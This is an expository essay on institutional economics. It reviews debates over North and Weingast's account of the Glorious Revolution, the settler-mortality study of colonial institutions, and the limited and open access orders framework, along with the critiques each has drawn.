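| Year | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on a new long-term loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.0 | none made; 6–30% on short-term loans |
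| 1693–95 | 8.4 (1695) | 14% (1693) |
| 1697 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | 54.0 (1720) | 5% (1721) |
| 1730–31 | 51.4 (1730) | 3% (1731) |

A borrower who wants much more money normally has to pay a higher interest rate. After the Revolution of 1688, the English government borrowed far more and eventually paid a lower rate, which suggests that lenders had come to trust it. But the first large loans cost 14 percent, and the rate took almost forty years to fall to 3 percent. North and Weingast attributed the delay to the time lenders needed to gain experience with the new institutions.

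Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, found instead that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century and jumped with political instability. The rates also moved together with Dutch rates, which an English constitution can hardly explain. In another version of the paper, they reported that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British debt rose in the decades after 1688. The historian Anne Murphy argued that by 1696 faith in Parliament's promises had eroded significantly.

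These findings badly weaken the argument from interest rates, but the argument from the amount of debt is stronger. By North and Weingast's figures, the debt was about as large as a year's national income in 1720. Sussman and Yafeh considered the debt low for nearly a century, but the 1720 level is low only compared with the much larger war debts that came later. The government's debt had grown from £1 million to almost £17 million in nine years, so it had found willing lenders, even if it had to pay them high interest at first.

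Other critics say that the most important reforms came gradually, before 1688. This counts against treating the Revolution as a sudden break, but it agrees with North's own view, published a year later, that institutions overwhelmingly change in small steps. Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defended the break by identifying a different set of constitutional reforms and arguing that earlier precedents had not made them less revolutionary. The dispute is mostly about public finance. North and Weingast admitted that the data were too sparse for a major test of whether private property became safer and the economy grew as a result of the Revolution.

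### What do the deaths of settlers reveal?

Rich countries tend to have secure property, but they can also afford better courts, so the correlation across countries does not show whether secure property makes countries rich or the reverse. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, is the best-known statistical test of an idea close to North's. To address this problem, they looked for an instrumental variable, in this case something that had shaped institutions long ago but had no other effect on incomes today.

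"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" uses the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies to study how institutions affect income. Fewer than 9 soldiers per thousand died each year in New Zealand, compared with about 2,000 per thousand in Nigeria. The rate could exceed 1,000 because the army kept replacing the dead. Europeans settled where they could survive and demanded the rights they had at home. Elsewhere, a few officials set up a regime to extract wealth. If those early institutions persisted, old death rates should predict how secure property is now, and any link between the death rates and modern income should run through institutions.

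Acemoglu and colleagues scored how safe investments were from government seizure on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged over 1985–95. Across 64 former colonies, one extra point of security multiplied income per person by about 2.6. Chile scored roughly 2.2 points higher than Nigeria, which by this estimate would make it about eight times as rich, and it was actually about eleven times as rich.

David Albouy checked the sources and published his objections in 2012. For 36 of the 64 countries, the death rate had been borrowed from another country, often on what he considered mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also mixed soldiers in barracks with forced labourers and with soldiers on campaign, who die faster than those in barracks. After he corrected for these problems, death rates no longer reliably predicted the security of property, and the main estimate became too imprecise to be useful.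 Acemoglu and colleagues replied that he had discarded nearly 60 percent of the sample and had classified campaigns inconsistently. They also showed that their result held when they capped the death rate at 250 per thousand, so it did not depend on the extreme figures. The cap deals with extreme figures such as Nigeria's, but it does less for countries with borrowed figures, since those can be wrong without being extreme.

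Edward Glaeser and co-authors raised a different objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that would hold even if every death rate were correct. Settlers brought their education and an interest in schools as well as rules, so death rates might affect modern income through human capital, the skills and knowledge of the population. When Glaeser and co-authors used historical instruments to compare the two explanations, schooling predicted income and constraints on government did not. They added that the security score measures what governments choose to do, which a dictator can change. South Korea, for example, began its rapid growth under a dictator.

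In 2014, Acemoglu, Robinson and Francisco Gallego responded to the claim that human capital explains more than institutions do. They noted that the estimated effect of schooling on national income was far larger than the roughly 6 to 10 percent that an extra year of school typically adds to a worker's earnings. When they used the historical presence of Protestant missionaries to isolate differences in schooling, its effect fell to about that range, while the effect of institutions remained large. This weakens the human capital claim, although missionaries may have changed more than schooling.

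North's account of American land policy suggests why rules are so hard to separate from the people who live under them, since a rule can determine who settles a place and those settlers can then change its rules. The Northwest Ordinance banned slavery, and North argued that the ban drew many settlers from New England, who were more literate than other settlers and helped bring about early public investment in schools.

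## How do societies contain violence, and how did some open access to all?

North's self-interested king could sell monopolies because he already had the power to enforce them. In *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, North, Wallis and Weingast (2006) rejected that starting point, including North's earlier use of it. They argued that every state is an organization whose members have their own interests and often their own soldiers. Most rulers depended on lords, generals or clan leaders who could turn against them, so an economist cannot assume that the ruler will be able to enforce the rules. Merchants can rely on a third party to enforce their agreements, but nobody stands above the state to enforce the bargain among its most powerful members, so each of them has to find it worth keeping. *Violence and Social Orders* builds a theory of history on this problem.

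### Why would armed rivals keep the peace?

The theory starts with two specialists in violence who live near each other. Each protects a small group of clients and is the other's greatest danger. Neither disarms, because whoever does so first may be killed. But they can agree to respect each other's control of land, labour and capital. People produce more in peace, and the surplus goes to the two leaders as rent. Because war would destroy some of that rent, each leader has reason to believe the other will not attack. Both stay armed, partly to deter each other and partly to intimidate their own clients. Wiping out the rival would not bring lasting security, because new specialists in violence always appear.

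In an invented example, each leader earns 60 a year in peace and 20 a year at war. A surprise attack earns 80 once, but war follows for good. If next year's income counts for a fraction d of this year's, peace holds when

60 ≥ 80 − 60d

so d must be at least 1/3. An attacker gains 20 now and loses 40 in every later year. Only a very impatient leader, or one who expects to lose power soon, would attack.

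Suppose that much of the leaders' income comes from trade monopolies, and a reform lets anyone trade. Customers gain, but competition cuts each leader's peace income to 30. An attacker then gains 50 at once and gives up only 10 a year, so d must be at least 5/6 to keep the peace. Two leaders who value next year's income at 70 percent of this year's would keep the peace before the reform but fight after it. Opening the market is dangerous in this case because it lowers the reward for peace and leaves the reward for attacking unchanged. The extra output could in principle be used to compensate the leaders, but they would have to trust whoever promised it.

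Sharing power has a similar drawback. If the two leaders split their 120 with a third and nothing else changes, each gets 40 and d must be at least 2/3. But a larger coalition is better at defeating outsiders, so its members have to weigh that strength against a smaller share of the rents for each of them.

In *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, North, Wallis and colleagues (2007) used this reasoning to explain why imported reforms often fail. Competition and free elections threaten the rents that hold a coalition together, so the elite resists or subverts them. Many ordinary people also resist them, since they would suffer in a civil war.

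### Limited and open access

A limited access order, or natural state, keeps peace among the powerful by reserving valuable privileges for them. One of the most valuable is the right to form an organization whose contracts the state will enforce. North and his colleagues argue that such orders replaced hunter-gatherer bands about 10,000 years ago and still exist in most of the world.

In an open access order, all citizens may form economic, political and social organizations, and citizens make up most of the population. Without the second condition, a society that gave equal rights only to a small elite would qualify. A firm in an open access order can still earn rents, for example from a new product, but rivals may enter the market and compete those rents away, whereas in a limited access order the state keeps rivals out.

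Limited access orders differ enormously in wealth and stability, so the theory divides them into three types along a spectrum.

| Type | The state | Other organizations |
|---|---|---|
| **Fragile** | Barely survives; each faction has its own means of violence | Very few that last |
| **Basic** | Durable, and the main organization | Some, mostly run by the elite and closely tied to the government |
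| **Mature** | Durable | Many, with longer lives, but only those the government supports |

In 2007, North and colleagues listed Haiti, Somalia and Afghanistan among their examples of fragile orders. Countries can move up or down the spectrum, but moving up it is a different task from leaving it for open access. They described the first task as raising income per person from about $400 to $8,000, and the second as raising it from $8,000 to $35,000.

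The same formal rule can work differently in limited and open access orders. North and colleagues cited an October 2006 report in *The Economist* from before an election in Bangladesh. One of the main parties admitted handing out staves to its followers, and politicians were buying bullet-proof vests. In *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests*, Wallis (2008) questioned whether North's picture of rules governing players fits limited access orders, where he thought organizations constrain the rules. American Democrats accepted the Supreme Court's ruling on the 2000 presidential election even though it went against their party. Kenyan leaders, by contrast, changed the constitution in early 2008 to create the office of prime minister and so end the violence between their followers. A coalition of armed rivals must adjust the rules to suit its organizations in this way whenever the balance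 of strength shifts.

The theory of the "double balance" explains why societies that open only their political system or only their economic system should be rare. Each system needs its own balance, such as a balance of military power within the ruling coalition, and the two systems must also match each other. Politicians who control entry into business will undermine economic competition, while a few families with most of the rents can buy off or block political competitors. A lasting change in one system therefore requires a change in the other.

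Evidence from the former Soviet Union counts against a strict version of this claim. In *Varieties of Limited Access Orders*, Ademmer, Langbein and Börzel measured political and economic access in seven post-Soviet states and found four types of limited access order. Regimes could remain stable with different degrees of political and economic access. The double balance may still hold over longer periods, since none of the seven had become an open access order. But if the theory allows a mismatch to last for decades, it can't help a reformer much in predicting the next few years.

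### The doorstep conditions

In *The Transition from Limited to Open Access Orders*, North, Wallis and Weingast (2009) divided the transition into two steps. Members of the elite first come to deal with each other impersonally, so that a lord's personal privileges become rights of everyone of his rank. They then extend such rights to the wider population. A society must meet three conditions to complete the first step, which puts it "on the doorstep".

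The first is the rule of law for elites, which means that courts make decisions that bind members of the elite and show no bias between them. The laws may be grossly unequal, as long as the courts treat people of the same rank alike.

Elites also need organizations that outlive their members, such as corporations, which don't end when an owner dies as a partnership does. The state has to become such an organization too, because a ruler whose promises lapse at his death cannot guarantee the rights of a company meant to outlive him. Imperial Rome never did, although many of its institutions lasted for centuries. New emperors could cancel any agreement their predecessors had made, and they routinely ignored their predecessors' wills and sometimes killed the heirs named in them. On this account, the English state became a lasting organization when responsibility for government debt moved from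 the king to the king-in-parliament.

The last condition is unified political control of the military. In most limited access orders, several factions have their own forces, because an unarmed faction would soon lose its wealth to an armed one. Traders and priests therefore align with a military patron in case war breaks out, and are wary of contracts with people who have a different patron. Once a single organization controls all the armed forces and answers to a political authority, traders and priests can deal with anyone.

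North and colleagues considered this the hardest condition to meet. A faction will give up its soldiers only if the others agree on what counts as a wrongful use of force, and if civilian organizations are strong enough to punish it. Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers also had to coordinate against a cheat, but here the cheat would have an army. The framework identifies what the factions need to agree on, but it doesn't explain why any of them would disarm before seeing the agreement work.

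### How did access open?

Elites rarely set out to abolish their own privileges. The explanation of how access opened must therefore be a series of steps that each served the ruling coalition at the time, even if nobody intended the eventual result.

Massachusetts is the clearest example. In the early nineteenth century, American states tightly controlled who could open a bank, and Massachusetts owned shares in the banks it protected. In the 1810s it introduced a tax on bank capital to limit entry. But the tax brought in more than the dividends did, so the state sold its shares and let new banks open. By the early 1830s the tax supplied more than half of the state's revenue, and Massachusetts had more banks and more bank capital than any other state. Several New England states copied it.

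The business corporation followed a similar course. English elites created the first ones in the sixteenth century to exploit monopolies. The Russia Company, for example, belonged to powerful aristocrats and had the sole right to trade with Russia. By the 1790s corporations were well established in England, France, the Low Countries and the United States, but few people could obtain a charter. In the nineteenth century, governments issued many more charters, turning the privilege into something close to a right. This was much easier than inventing the corporation from scratch would have been.

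These cases show convincingly how a privilege can spread once courts work and companies last. They explain less about the earlier and harder step of persuading rival warlords to disarm, which Massachusetts did not have to do before it could license more banks.

North and colleagues wrote in 2006 that Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States each took about fifty years to make the transition to open access, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. They counted only eight transitions since the Second World War, and named Taiwan, South Korea, Ireland and Spain as rapid ones. Athens, republican Rome and the city-states of Renaissance Italy seemed to have reached the doorstep of the transition without completing it.

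The dates of the transition are debatable. The 2009 book puts it at 1850 for Britain and the United States and 1880 for France. In 1850 Americans held more than three million people in slavery, and women could not vote in any of the three countries. These countries were open by the book's dates only if we take a narrow view of who counted as a citizen or define openness solely by how easily citizens could form companies and parties.

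### Can country studies test the framework?

*In the Shadow of Violence*, edited by North, Wallis and colleagues, applies the framework to nine developing countries, from the Democratic Republic of Congo to Mexico, Chile and South Korea. Its closing chapter, *Lessons* (2012), focuses on how a place like Congo could become more like Zambia or Mexico. The editors put this ahead of the transition to open access because they thought it was more important in human terms. They also concluded that attempts to introduce open markets, elections and secure property rights directly into limited access orders often fail to produce development and sometimes make violence worse.

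Such studies can show that the framework makes sense of very different countries, but it is hard to see what finding would have refuted it. It can be used to explain any peace by saying that a country's rents match the strength of its factions, and any outbreak of fighting by saying that they no longer do. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure the factions' strength before the fighting started and predict which countries would stay peaceful. Gray (2015), in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development*, also pointed out that the theory treats the threat of violence as equivalent to violence itself, and that a threat nobody carries out leaves little for a researcher to count.

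Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn (2012), in *Institutional Transformations, Polity and Economic Outcomes*, tried to test the three doorstep conditions. They chose indicators for each, compared these with political and economic variables, and then used a statistical method to separate causes from effects. But North and colleagues had already warned that cross-country studies of institutions could be deeply misleading, because the same institution can support either order. For example, a country might have a company law that looks sound on paper but that only the president's friends can use.

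In *The Violence Trap*, Cox, North and Weingast (2019) later argued that few countries open access because doing so is usually feasible only when the economy is already complex, but an economy seldom becomes complex until access has opened. Pratt, a blogger, quotes their figures for the median gap between violent regime changes, which is seven years in the poorest half of the world's countries, twelve and a half in the richest developing ones, and sixty in the richest tenth.

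A complex economy helps keep the peace because civil war disrupts it badly and its profits are hard to seize. In the example of the two leaders, suppose complexity cuts the gain from a surprise attack from 80 to 40 and the income from war from 20 to 5. Peace under free entry then requires d to be at least 2/7, less than the 1/3 required under monopolies. Open markets therefore endanger peace mainly where there is still a lot of wealth to seize.

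### Were elites the only builders?

The political scientist Robert Bates found the book "intriguing, entertaining, irritating, and provocative". *Understanding the economics of limited access orders* (van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw, 2016) lists Bates (2010) among the reviewers who complained that the book left unclear what problems and choices its actors face. The book, by design, offered no formal model or testable hypotheses, so van Bavel and colleagues built a model.

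In their model, each specialist in violence chooses between joining the ruling coalition and operating alone as a warlord. Coalition members expect to tax the same producers again, so they may keep taxes low to encourage production. A warlord has no secure territory, so he takes everything he can reach. Low taxes increase output, but they also make raiding more attractive, so some members leave the coalition to become warlords. Society ends up with either high taxes and a strong elite or low taxes and many warlords. This weakens an important part of the original theory, because peace can produce large rents and still fail to attract everyone with an army.

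Van Bavel and colleagues also objected that the book credits elites and the state with founding nearly all lasting organizations. From the eleventh century onwards, craftsmen, merchants and peasants in western Europe founded thousands of guilds, town communities and village associations. These organizations settled most disputes internally. Towns also sold perpetual annuities, which investors would hardly have bought if they had expected the towns to dissolve. In 1302, at the Battle of the Golden Spurs, militias from Flemish guilds, towns and villages defeated a French royal army with 2,500 knights. Incomes grew earliest in Italy and the Low Countries, where such organizations were strongest. Van Bavel and colleagues would therefore start the story in the eleventh century and pay less attention to England.

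The historical evidence seriously corrects the book, which discusses medieval and early modern towns only through the case of eighteenth-century Lille. The economic argument is weaker, because the model assumes that guilds and towns shield output from plunder and so was almost bound to show that they raise production. Many guilds also kept outsiders from practising a trade, and Florence used its power to exploit the surrounding countryside, so ordinary producers could evidently build limited access orders of their own.

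Gray thought that the framework treats violence as one more transaction cost, ignoring the people who get rich from it, and that it idealizes open access orders. The book describes big firms in these orders as only tangentially involved in politics, which leaves out lobbying and the influence of multinational companies on poorer countries. She also noted that it puts 1970s Tanzania in the same category as Nazi Germany, a category too broad to explain much about how people live in the societies it includes.

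Her complaint that the framework leaves out the international system is only partly fair. North and colleagues said that military and economic competition between countries is one way access can widen, and suggested that China's success was making reform easier for India's elite to accept. But they said much less about how rich countries help keep particular coalitions in power elsewhere.

Gray preferred the work of the economist Mushtaq Khan, who attributes weak formal rules to a shortage of capitalist profits. Where few firms are profitable, the state cannot afford to enforce its rules, and powerful groups protect their incomes through patron-client networks. On this view, industry has to grow before impersonal rules can take hold. South Korea's rapid growth under a dictator fits that sequence, although North and colleagues also allow for considerable growth in a limited access order.

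Gray's most troubling objection is that if peace among elites comes first, a donor could use the theory to justify supporting a repressive government. North and colleagues proposed no concrete policies in 2007, and they argued that even people outside the elite usually prefer a regime that keeps order to one that has collapsed. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how much repression a donor should tolerate, since the two leaders in the example earn 60 each whether their peasants are merely poor or close to starving.
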